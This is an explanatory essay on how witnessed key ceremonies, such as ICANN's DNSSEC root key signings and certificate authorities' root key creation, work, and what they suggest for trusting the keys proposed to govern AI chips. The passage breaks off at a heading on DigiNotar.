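# Public witnessing of cryptographic key ceremonies as a model for overseeing AI chips

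## What is a key ceremony, and which keys would control AI chips?

A key ceremony is an event at which people create, use or destroy a valuable cryptographic key in front of witnesses. The key is a secret number, and whoever has it can issue instructions that other computers will accept as genuine. Participants follow a written script while cameras record them, and afterwards people who were present sign a statement of what they saw. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, holds ceremonies for the key at the top of that system. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, also hold them.

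Researchers have proposed controls on AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models, so that governments can check or limit the use of advanced AI. These controls rely on the same kind of keys. A chip would use one key to prove which chip it is, and governments or other bodies would use others to approve the rules under which it runs. It is an open question whether ceremonies could make these keys credible to people who trust neither the chip makers nor the governments.

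A key is only information, so a copy works exactly as well as the original. An engineer could photograph the key just after its creation, or a doctored machine could write it to a hidden memory card. Signatures made with the copy would pass every check, and no later inspection of the original would reveal the theft. Any evidence that nobody took a copy has to come from who was present when the key was created, what equipment they used and what left the room.

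### Signatures, hashes and the devices that hold keys

A signature scheme uses two linked keys. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the published public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the holder computes 2⁷ = 128 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 29. Anyone can then check the signature by computing 29³ and confirming that its remainder on division by 33 is 2, the original message. This private key is easy to work out because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and their security depends on how hard such numbers are to factor. A large quantum computer could factor them, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends signature schemes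 designed to resist one.

In practice, people sign a hash of a file instead of the file itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the letters "abc" into a string of 64 characters beginning ba7816bf, and any change to the input produces an unrelated string. People at a ceremony can read a hash aloud and compare it with a printed copy, which would be impractical with a program of several million characters.

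A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and signs with it without releasing it. Staff at a certificate authority, for example, send in a hash and get back a signature without seeing the key. HSMs vary in strength. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken those four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. Many HSMs can also export an encrypted backup, because losing the only copy of a key would be a serious problem for an organisation. Whether a key can leave the HSM therefore depends partly on how staff set it up.

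A threshold, or k of n, spreads control over several holders. For example, a vault that opens when any two of three managers turn their keys has a threshold of two of three. Engineers build the cryptographic version in two ways. They can give each holder a separate private key and have the device at the other end count valid signatures, or they can divide a single key among the holders. In a simple way of dividing it, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point leaves every height equally possible. In this simple form, whoever divides the key has all of it first and could keep a copy. Separate keys avoid this problem, but witnesses then have several events to watch instead of one.

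Every chain of signatures also starts at a trust anchor, the public key that a device accepts without further proof and uses to check all others. A new phone, for instance, leaves the factory with its maker's public key inside and will load only system software that carries a matching signature. The trust anchor is not secret, but it still needs protection because an attacker who can replace it doesn't need to steal a private key.

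### How keys would control AI chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons regulators focus on computing power: large concentrations of it are detectable, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the amount in use is measurable. But existing controls do not track a chip after its sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

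Location verification addresses that problem. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time t, the chip is within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds means a distance of at most 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would suffice, at a cost of under a million dollars over several years. The server must also verify that the answer came from the right chip, so the chip signs it with its own private key. A smuggler with a copy of that key could answer from an ordinary computer beside the server while the real chip ran on another continent.

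Licensing would go further than reporting. A chip would need a signed permission to operate, which would run out with time or use, and the chip would slow down or stop without a new one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an off-switch has to work this way because the owner, who controls what reaches the chip, could block a message telling it to stop but could not forge a renewal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each check the permission separately, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. According to Ansari, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

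The most ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Petrie and colleagues describe a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor", which all data and instructions pass through on their way in or out. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the chip has done, for example that a company trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without disclosing anything else about the model. Engineers could also configure it to enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, the device erases the private keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The rules are stored in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and an agreed group can change them by signing a new version.

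Part of this already exists in Nvidia's H100, whose confidential computing feature shields data on the chip from whoever operates the machine. Ansari reports that Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, that the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and that it can produce an attestation, a signed statement about itself that another computer can verify. So AI chips already receive secret keys in factories, for commercial reasons. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early-access version covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

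Most of the rest has only been proposed. Ansari grades mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but without working prototypes) or "speculative". None of the entries that depend most on keys is graded "currently deployable".

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks through software | Near-term |
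| Location checks in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Licences built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licences able to resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded across the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verified claims from flexHEG devices | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that location checks and licensing can be added to chips already in use only if those chips have suitable firmware, so even these near-term measures will never cover many of today's chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers and listed resistance to tampering, possibly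 by states, among the open problems. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them.

A key's creation can be witnessed only as it happens. Most of the keys in these proposals do not exist yet, so witnesses could still watch them being created.

### An example, and three events to watch

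Suppose one million governed chips are in use around the world. Five rule signers, which might be states or groups of states, each hold one private key. A chip accepts new firmware only when at least four of the five have signed it. Each version expires after three months, and a chip without a newer version then stops working. This example is invented, but its parts are based on the flexHEG reports, where three months is the usual example of a firmware lifetime. The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires every signer to agree, on the grounds that major states would insist on a veto. The four-of-five rule follows the voting system the paper discusses as the main alternative.

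With these numbers, no single signer can impose a rule or block one. Any two can block a rule by refusing to sign, and if they keep refusing, all million chips stop within three months. A thief needs four keys. If each key independently had a 5% chance of being in the wrong hands, the chance that at least four were would be 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. That figure holds only if the risks are independent. If the five signers create their keys on the same model of machine, set up by the same technician, one dishonest act could expose all five. The chance would then return to about 1 in 20, and requiring four signatures would add almost no protection.

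Outsiders would have reason to watch on three occasions. One is provisioning, the step in manufacture when a chip receives a private key, a certificate for the matching public key, and the rule signers' public keys, which serve as its trust anchors. A factory insider who keeps a copy of the chip's private key can sign false statements in the chip's name, for example that it is idle in Oslo when it is training a forbidden model elsewhere. The maker's certifying key is even more valuable, because an insider could use it to issue valid identities to chips that do not exist. Someone could also take control of the rules for a batch of chips without stealing any key, by replacing four of the real trust anchors with public keys of his own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore makes outside trust in its design conditional on detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and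 the key provisioning.

The rule-signing keys are created far less often, and the stakes are much higher. An insider who copied any four of the five signers' private keys could rewrite the rules on all one million chips, perhaps years later. A key's secrecy also depends on the random numbers used to make it, so an insider who has rigged the random number generator can work out the key elsewhere without taking anything from the room. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. People watching a machine that used this standard would have seen nothing wrong.

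Rule updates happen at least every three months in the example. The signers' private keys are again at risk, but an insider can do great damage without learning any of them, by getting the signers to sign the wrong thing. The person who prepares the file could show the signers the rules they agreed on but pass the HSM the hash of a different version. The chips would then receive genuine signatures on rules that nobody approved. The insider could also have two versions signed, publish one and send the other to a few favoured data centres.

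### Who is in the room

Four kinds of people attend or examine a key ceremony, and descriptions of ceremonies often fail to distinguish them. The operator runs the equipment and follows the script. A key holder provides something the ceremony needs to succeed, such as a smart card, a share of a key or a signature. An auditor checks the procedure and the records against a published standard and gives a professional opinion, sometimes without having been present. A witness watches the ceremony and then signs a statement of what they saw.

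These roles differ in what happens when someone refuses to cooperate. The ceremony cannot start without an operator. Key holders can stop it if enough of them stay away; in the example, two would be enough. A dissatisfied auditor withholds a clean report, and customers or regulators may then stop relying on the key. If a witness refuses to sign, the key still works. A witness can only tell other people, which matters only if the witness noticed the problem and is believed.

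That weakness has an advantage, because nobody can gain control of a chip by bribing or threatening a witness, as they might with a key holder. The organisers can also replace witnesses every time without changing any equipment. Combining the roles of witness and key holder loses some of this advantage. A government delegate who brings one of the five signing keys will see everything that happens, but has an interest in the outcome and may prefer to keep quiet about a mistake by their own side. An auditor paid by the chip maker has a financial reason to keep quiet.

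The chip proposals mostly rely on states and specialists as observers. Ansari's 20 mechanisms include physical inspection and on-site auditing, modeled on international nuclear inspections, but none provides for public observers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that cameras and on-site staff monitor production, with, for example, one person from each major bloc present at all times. These representatives are the closest the flexHEG plans come to witnesses, but they would depend on governments for their positions, and citizens of countries outside the blocs would have to take their word. Under the same plan, outside security researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break them.

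*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would give the public a much larger role, in deciding whether an AI agent may run. The people whom an agent affects would contribute to a fund for or against it, in a special currency. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, which favours numbers over wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each, 20 in total, produce (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and outweigh one opponent who gives 36 units and produces 36. If the supporters win by a sufficient margin and the agent is within separately certified safety limits, it receives a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing, and the chip halts when that amount runs out. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority. They suggest giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or representatives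 of the affected people, a minimum number of whom would have to act together to sign. But if an insider had copied the key on the day it was created, they could license an agent that the public had voted down, and every chip would accept the signature.

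## What happens at the DNSSEC root key ceremony?

The best-known key ceremony protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. When someone types a website's name, their computer asks a resolver, a server that most internet providers run for their customers, for the site's numerical address. The resolver finds the answer by asking other DNS servers. In the original design, answers carried no proof of where they came from, so an attacker whose false answer arrived first could send the user to his own server. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the DNS, adds signatures that the resolver can check.

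The signatures form a chain. The owner of example.org signs its address, and the operator of .org signs a hash of the owner's public key. The root zone, a short list at the top of the DNS that shows where to find .org, .com and every other ending, carries a signed hash of .org's key. There is no higher zone to sign the root's own key, so resolvers store that public key as their trust anchor. Anyone with the matching private key could forge every link below it. DNSSEC only lets a resolver confirm that an answer is the one the name's owner published. It doesn't hide which sites people visit, and a fraudulent site can have valid signatures.

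The root zone uses two kinds of key, each held by a different organisation. Verisign, the American company that maintains the zone, explained the division in an article for the industry news site CircleID (2023). ICANN holds the key-signing key (KSK), which signs only other keys. Verisign holds the zone-signing key (ZSK), which signs everything else in the zone and is needed whenever an entry changes. The KSK can therefore stay offline in a safe for most of the year.

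Verisign replaces its key every three months. Before each quarter, it sends ICANN a key signing request, a file containing the public keys for that quarter arranged in slots of about ten days. ICANN returns a signature for each slot. The signatures expire, so an old one soon becomes useless to a thief, but this also means ICANN can't postpone a ceremony for long. If the signatures ran out, resolvers that check them would start rejecting answers for the entire DNS. The signers in the invented chip example would face the same kind of deadline, because the firmware expires after three months.

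### Ceremony 62, step by step

ICANN has two sites for the KSK, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) department runs the ceremonies and held the 62nd in El Segundo on 12 August 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists the objectives as signing Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and destroying two old HSMs. The ceremony was scheduled for 1 p.m. to 5 p.m., and the organisers kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

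The ceremony's script is public. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, the notice for a November 2025 ceremony, recommends that observers read the draft beforehand. This helps because an observer who doesn't know the next step can't notice that the operator skipped it.

People first pass through a series of guarded zones, or tiers. Ondřej Filip, in slides for Czech and Slovak network operators, numbers the ceremony room as tier 4, the safe room as tier 5, the safes as tier 6 and the deposit boxes inside one of them as tier 7. The ceremony administrator, an ICANN employee who carries out most of the script, may enter the first three tiers alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* requires an internal witness, another employee, to accompany the administrator into the ceremony room and the safe room. A second pair of employees stays in the ceremony room while the first pair is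 in the safe room, so nobody is ever alone in either. A visitor can see how many people are present, but someone watching the stream sees only what the cameras cover and has to take the outer doors and guards on trust.

Two more employees, the safe security controllers, then open the two safes. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, one safe contains the HSMs and supporting equipment, and the other contains the smart cards that activate the HSMs. The cards are in deposit boxes with two locks each. The administrator has the guard key that fits all the boxes, and each crypto officer, a volunteer from outside ICANN, has the key to his or her own box. Observers can see who opens each safe and box during the ceremony, but not whether somebody opened the same safe the week before.

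Staff store the equipment and cards in tamper-evident plastic bags, which have printed serial numbers and can't be opened without visible damage. ICANN's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2012), written to train operators in the method, has the administrator inspect each bag and read out its number so that participants can compare it with the number recorded in the earlier script. IANA posts the annotated script of every ceremony, so first-time visitors and remote viewers can compare the numbers as well as veterans can, although the seal is harder to examine remotely. A matching number on an undamaged bag rules out casual tampering, but an insider who obtained a second bag with the same number could still have swapped the bags.

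The laptop that sends commands to the HSM boots from a disc. In the training script, the operator computes the disc's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the printed value. The 2026 records include the disc image and its published hash, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and a programmer can check the image for malicious code. A matching hash only shows that the disc has the published contents. But a laptop with doctored hardware could display the right hash whatever was on the disc, and nobody in the room would notice.

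The crypto officers then produce their cards. Each HSM has seven cards, any three of which will activate it. IANA tries to have at least four officers present so that one absence won't leave too few. If each officer had an independent 5% chance of falling ill or missing a flight, inviting exactly three would give a 14% chance of having too few. With four invited, two or more would have to be absent, and the chance would fall to 1.4%. Everyone in the room can count the cards and see that each came from a different officer's box.

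Before signing, the participants confirm that the signing request on the laptop is the one Verisign sent. A Verisign representative brings a copy of its hash and reads it aloud as 32 ordinary words from a fixed list, one for each pair of characters, because words are easier to follow. The others compare them with the words on the screen, and the administrator continues only if nobody objects. This check is perhaps the most useful part for an outsider, since the two versions of the hash come from different organisations. A later section discusses how accurately people compare such strings.

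The signing takes very little time. According to the time stamps in the log file names, the first run in August 2026 began two hours after the scheduled start, and the fourth began sixteen minutes later. ICANN needed four runs because it was about to replace the KSK and wanted signatures ready in case something went wrong. One set of signatures was for putting the new key into use, one for returning to the old key after a failed start, one for keeping the old key in use for another quarter, and one for withdrawing the new key altogether. Witnesses could see the administrator run the command four times and the success messages on the screen, but they couldn't see inside the HSM, which is the only place where the private key is used.

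The internal witness follows the script throughout the ceremony and writes down every departure from it as an exception. An observer who notices something can check afterwards whether it appears in the annotated script. Exceptions are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, said ceremony 57 in April 2025 was the first without any since the officer took up the role two years earlier. A record with many small mistakes is more believable than one with none, but frequent exceptions could also lead people to stop asking about them.

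At the end, staff put the equipment into new bags, enter the new bag numbers in the script and lock everything away. In August 2026 they also destroyed critical components of the two old HSMs and published a certificate. The public record of that ceremony contains the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras at 3.8 gigabytes each, the signing logs, and logs from the laptop and the working HSM. Someone who missed the stream can use it to reconstruct nearly everything the participants saw.

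### Volunteers, visitors and auditors

The crypto officers belong to a larger group that ICANN calls Trusted Community Representatives, made up of seven officers for each site and seven recovery key share holders. All come from the technical community, and most are network engineers or run internet registries. Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, was one of the officers for Culpeper. In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2017) listed helping to open his deposit box as the first of his two responsibilities and called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful". IANA also expects officers to vouch to the wider community that the ceremony went properly.

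Each officer takes home a metal key to a box in ICANN's safe, where the smart cards stay between ceremonies. The administrator, the internal witness and the two safe controllers are all ICANN employees. In principle, the four of them could open both safes, drill three boxes and activate an HSM without any officer, provided they also got past the alarms and cameras. The three-card rule would delay them only for as long as it took to drill three small locks. The officers would find the drilled locks and torn bags at the next ceremony. The protection therefore depends on the officers coming back to inspect the locks and bags, which makes their role as witnesses more important here than their role as key holders.

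The seven recovery key share holders have no role in an ordinary ceremony, and they keep their cards themselves, far from both sites. If the HSMs failed and ICANN had to rebuild the KSK from an encrypted backup, five of the seven would have to combine their shares to decrypt it. The shares work like the points on a line in the previous section, except that they lie on a curve that takes five points to determine instead of two. In April 2024 ICANN replaced two of the holders and issued new cards.

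Anyone may be an external witness. IANA's list of roles mentions interested members of the public and reporters, but the room has space for only a few, and everyone else watches the stream. External witnesses are the closest the DNSSEC system has to lay witnesses, though someone who applies to attend a key ceremony in El Segundo is unlikely to be a typical member of the public.

An outside auditor also attends. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), now in its eighth edition, sets out the rules for running the KSK. In one published audit report, ICANN asserted that its controls had been effective for the whole year from December 2018 to November 2019. Witnesses could not make that claim, because four ceremonies of four hours each cover only 16 hours, less than 0.2% of a year. For the rest of the year, outsiders depend on tamper-evident bags, access records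 and the auditor.

### When the routine broke down

In February 2020, just before ceremony 40, the lock on a safe in El Segundo failed. It failed shut, as a good lock should, and a locksmith had to drill the safe. ICANN had planned the ceremony for Wednesday the 12th, but IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the full list of dates and agendas, puts it on Sunday the 16th. The keys to be signed were for the quarter beginning in April, so more than six weeks remained. Because a drilled door is no longer evidence that the contents are untouched, the participants had to rely on the numbered bags inside.

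Two months later the pandemic made travel almost impossible. The crypto officers sent their deposit-box keys ahead to ICANN's staff and followed ceremony 41 by video link. To avoid repeating this every quarter, ICANN signed keys for three quarters at once, covering July 2020 to March 2021. It did the same in February 2021 for the rest of that year.

During ceremony 41, the separation between ICANN and the officers was lost because ICANN employees held the HSMs, the guard key and the officers' keys. The cards still met the threshold of three, but the independent officers were watching on screens and could only have protested if they had seen something wrong. Because it signed ahead, ICANN also had to store signatures for future dates and keep them safe. Nothing is known to have gone wrong, and the DNS kept working, but the same would be true if someone had stolen a copy of the key and not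 yet used it.

The third disruption came from a supplier. ICANN created a new KSK in April 2023 and imported it at the second site in July, but abandoned it because the manufacturer discontinued the HSM. The key never signed the root zone, although witnesses had watched a valid ceremony to create it. ICANN gave this reason for abandoning the key in its June 2026 slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, and explained the following month that changing the HSM required a completely new key. It had created the replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

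### Replacing the key

Changing the KSK is difficult because millions of resolvers store its public half. ICANN first publishes the new public key in the root zone, signed with the old key. Most resolvers automatically add the new key to their trust anchors after it has appeared there continuously for 30 days. Resolvers with a manually entered key, or with software that nobody updates, don't add it and stop accepting signatures once ICANN stops signing with the old key.

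ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017. It postponed the change because resolvers were sending what ICANN (2018) called "confusing signals" about which keys they trusted, and carried it out on 11 October 2018 with little disruption. A key created before witnesses in Culpeper in October 2016 replaced the original one from 2010. ICANN revoked the old key three months after the change and deleted it from the HSMs during ceremonies later in 2019.

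The second change was supposed to follow three years after the first but took eight. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, ICANN published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers following the automatic procedure could trust it from 10 February. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors had adopted it, but many resolvers don't report. Two days before the change, Huston (2026), in *Rolling the root key*, was still asking how many resolvers had learned the new key, which people could not have known from watching its creation.

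ICANN switched to KSK-2024 on Sunday 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp names. The known problems were small. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, mentions an administrator whose older Ubuntu mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, leaving emails stuck, and a user whose ASUS router had only the old key. The newsletter's staff had also queried the root zone on the Monday morning and found the new key's signature on the list of keys, which they could do without ICANN's permission or attending a ceremony in El Segundo.

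The old key is still a valid trust anchor. ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027, remove it from the root zone on 22 March and delete it from the HSMs at a ceremony on 29 April. It intends to create the next KSK the following day.

That key will use a different algorithm. In *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), ICANN decided to go ahead with its plan to move from RSA to ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves that produces much shorter signatures. The root zone will contain both kinds of signature for about two years. To keep DNS replies small during that time, Verisign will shorten its RSA keys from 2048 to 1536 bits. Critics calculated that this lowers the keys' strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so breaking such a key would take between 65,000 and 4 million times less effort.

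ICANN answered that each of these keys is in use for only about 110 days, too little time for present methods to break even the smaller size. Its Security and Stability Advisory Committee considered the reduction advisable but wanted an independent estimate of what an attack would cost, while ICANN judged the existing reasoning sufficient. After twelve submissions, ICANN promised to publish criteria for moving between phases but left the plan's structure unchanged. Neither RSA nor ECDSA would be secure against a large quantum computer, so the algorithm will have to change again.

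Michael StJohns, who wrote the standard for automatic trust-anchor updates, worried that someone could replay an old set of signatures after the root had switched to another. ICANN prepares alternative sets, like those of August 2026, and each remains valid for its dates whether or not ICANN uses it. ICANN replied that preparing several sets was established practice and said it would consider his concern. The damage is limited because a set for one quarter expires soon after that quarter ends. But the witnesses see ICANN make four sets and don't see what happens to the three it doesn't use, because the ceremony is over by then.

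ECDSA also makes one kind of cheating easier to hide. The RSA method that the root uses allows only one correct signature for a given key and file, but each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number. The second half of the signature is s = (h + rd)/k modulo n, where h is the hash of the file, d the private key, k the secret number, r a value derived from k, and n a published constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get d = (sk − h)/r. If an HSM's maker could predict k, it could therefore calculate the private key from the public signatures, all of which would still be valid.

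### Does the watching create the trust?

After root key ceremony 25 in 2016, Kolkman published a signed witness statement through the Internet Society, in which he said that the ceremony provides the transparency the internet community needs to trust DNS data. His statement is good evidence of what he saw, but weak evidence for his claim about the community, because he was a participant and had no comparison group of internet users without ceremonies.

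DNSSEC has used witnesses, thresholds and publicly checkable signatures together since 2010, so its clean record can't be credited to any one of them. Still, one can work out which of them would catch a particular kind of attack.

| What goes wrong | People watching | Cards and locks | Public signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces Verisign's request with another file | The hash read aloud doesn't match | Help only if an officer notices and withdraws | The wrong keys appear in the root zone for all to see |
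| ICANN insiders use an HSM between ceremonies | Damaged bags or boxes at the next ceremony | Slow the insiders down | Help only if the forged signature reaches the public |
| The HSM creates a key that its maker can predict | Nothing to see | No help | Every signature passes |
| A thief uses a copied key against one victim | Nothing to see by then | No help | The victim's check passes; a comparison with other people's data could reveal it |

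Most day-to-day checking relies on public signatures. They let a newsletter in Germany confirm within a day that KSK-2024 was in use, and they would expose any false key that ICANN published to everyone. But they would not expose a careful thief who had copied the KSK. He could sign a zone key of his own, use it to forge an entry for .com, and show the result only to a victim whose internet connection he controlled. The victim's resolver would validate every signature, while the rest of the world still received the genuine root zone.

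Preventing copying has to rely on witnesses and thresholds, which depend on each other. Requiring three cards adds little protection if nobody checks the bags, and those checks don't help much if one employee can activate the HSM alone. Witnesses matter most on the few days when ICANN creates or moves a key. After the April 2024 ceremony, for example, an encrypted copy of KSK-2024 had to travel from Virginia to California, where staff imported it in July. Someone who watched only the quarterly signings would have missed the times when a copy was easiest to take.

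During the pandemic, the officers were no longer in the room but the cameras remained, and operators kept using the root key as before. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether the officers need to be physically present. It suggests that an established system can run for a year or so without them in the room. It doesn't show whether people would have accepted such a system in 2010, when few had reason to trust it yet.

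The adoption figures also don't measure confidence in the ceremonies. A resolver accepts a new key because the old one has signed it for 30 days or because a software update included it, and the resolver's owner may never have heard of the ceremonies. Verisign describes deploying KSK-2024 as largely invisible to the public. Any trust that witnessing produces must reach most users through the engineers who write resolver software and decide which root key to put in it. Many of those engineers know a crypto officer personally or could follow the ceremony script themselves. An AI chip maker asking foreign governments to trust its keys would not have that advantage.

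## Who watches when a certificate authority creates its root key?

Certificate authorities also create their most valuable keys at scripted ceremonies, but the witness is usually a paid auditor rather than volunteers and viewers of a public stream. An authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular website. When someone opens their bank's site, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file with the site's name, its public key and an authority's signature on both. The browser checks the signature and uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. If an attacker diverts the traffic to a server with a copy of the bank's pages, the browser will warn the user unless the attacker also has a certificate in the bank's name.

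Browser makers ship their browsers with a list of authorities' root certificates. These contain the public keys that serve as trust anchors, the starting points for checking other certificates. An authority uses its root private key to certify its own subordinate keys and uses those to sign websites' certificates, so the root key can stay offline, like ICANN's KSK.

The DNS has a single root, whereas browsers accept dozens of authorities, and almost any of them can certify any website. This is the opposite of a threshold, because a thief needs only one key and can steal it from whichever authority guards its keys worst. If there were 50 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of losing control of a key in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 40%.

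### The rule on creating a root key

The Baseline Requirements, which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum (2026), require an authority to prepare a script for creating its root key and follow it (section 6.1.1.1). The authority must either have a qualified auditor witness the key's creation or record the entire process on video. In both cases, a qualified auditor must then give a written opinion on whether the authority followed its procedure and on the controls that protected the key. Several employees must take part, so that no one person has everything needed to obtain the key, and they must create it inside a hardware security module (HSM).

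The "or" means the auditor doesn't have to be in the room. An auditor working from a recording can replay a step that went by too quickly, but can't ask the operator to turn the laptop round or open a bag the camera missed. The section doesn't require the authority to publish the recording or the script.

The full rule covers root keys, as well as subordinate keys that a different company will operate. For an authority's own subordinate keys, the Forum only recommends a script and a witness, although these keys sign certificates every day.

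Browser makers can ask for more. *MRSP 3.1*, a discussion on a public mailing list, includes draft wording for the root policy of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that would require a ceremony report from an auditor who witnessed the key's creation. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced a maximum age for root keys that authorities submit for inclusion. The limit shortens how long Mozilla must rely on an authority's own account of where the key has been.

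### What an auditor's report contains

On 3 September 2025 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, created two root keys in Utah. BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant* (2025) is the public evidence of how it did so, and is built around a statement by Let's Encrypt's own management, signed by its executive director. According to that statement, staff followed every step of a detailed script in a physically secured place, under the control of several people and with suitable hardware security modules (HSMs).

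BDO, an accounting firm, reviewed the script and observed the whole procedure in person. It also tested the controls over private keys, backup copies, passwords and physical keys. Its one-sentence opinion was that management's statement was "fairly stated, in all material respects". BDO sought "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

Outsiders can check one part themselves by comparing the SHA-256 hashes of the two root certificates, listed in an attachment, with the certificates in their own browser. A match links a certificate to that day's ceremony in Utah, but it can't show that nobody copied the private key.

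Readers don't learn who was in the room, which HSM model they used or whether anything went wrong. Small departures from the script are normal at ICANN's ceremonies, so there may well have been some in Utah too, and the phrase "in all material respects" allows for them. The script isn't attached, so an outside expert can't judge whether following it would have exposed a dishonest operator.

The opinion also covers only one day, while the certificates run until September 2045. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox will stop accepting a key for websites 15 years after its creation. Until then, outsiders depend on yearly audits. Let's Encrypt must keep its records of the keys' creation for at least two years after the keys and their certificates are gone, so an investigator could still consult them in 2040. But the Forum doesn't require it to show them to anyone except its auditor.

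Other reports are similar. IdenTrust's published report on a December 2024 ceremony shares whole sentences with the Let's Encrypt document, which suggests that both started from the same template. GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* (2025) is on a public website but has "Proprietary & Confidential" on its cover.

TÜV Trust IT's *Key Ceremony Report* (2026) records that the Swiss authority SwissSign created its root key on 19 May 2022 and issued the root certificate on 8 June. A witness who attended only on the first day would have had to trust that the key was handled properly for the next 20 days.

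### How this differs from the DNS root

| | DNS root key | Certificate authority's root key |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Volunteers, visitors, online viewers and a paid auditor | A paid auditor, in the room or from a recording |
| What outsiders can usually examine | Annotated script, footage, logs and software | The auditor's report |
| Who can act on a bad report | Resolver operators, who have no other root to turn to | A few browser makers, who can remove the authority |

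The two models overlap, since ICANN also has an auditor and Let's Encrypt has been more open than the rule requires. Let's Encrypt posted a preview of an upcoming root ceremony to *dev security policy*, a mailing list about Mozilla's rules, and a reader got an answer there to a technical question about the planned certificates, according to the list's index. The preview let outsiders look for mistakes in the plan, but didn't let them see whether staff followed it.

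The larger difference is what the audience can do about a serious mistake. If thousands of people watched ICANN make one, they would still have to use its key the next day. Few people read a certificate authority's ceremony report closely, but some of them work for browser makers, which can put the authority out of business. Browser makers can do this because websites can buy certificates elsewhere. A buyer who distrusted the only maker of a suitable AI chip would be more like a DNS user.

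### DigiNotar

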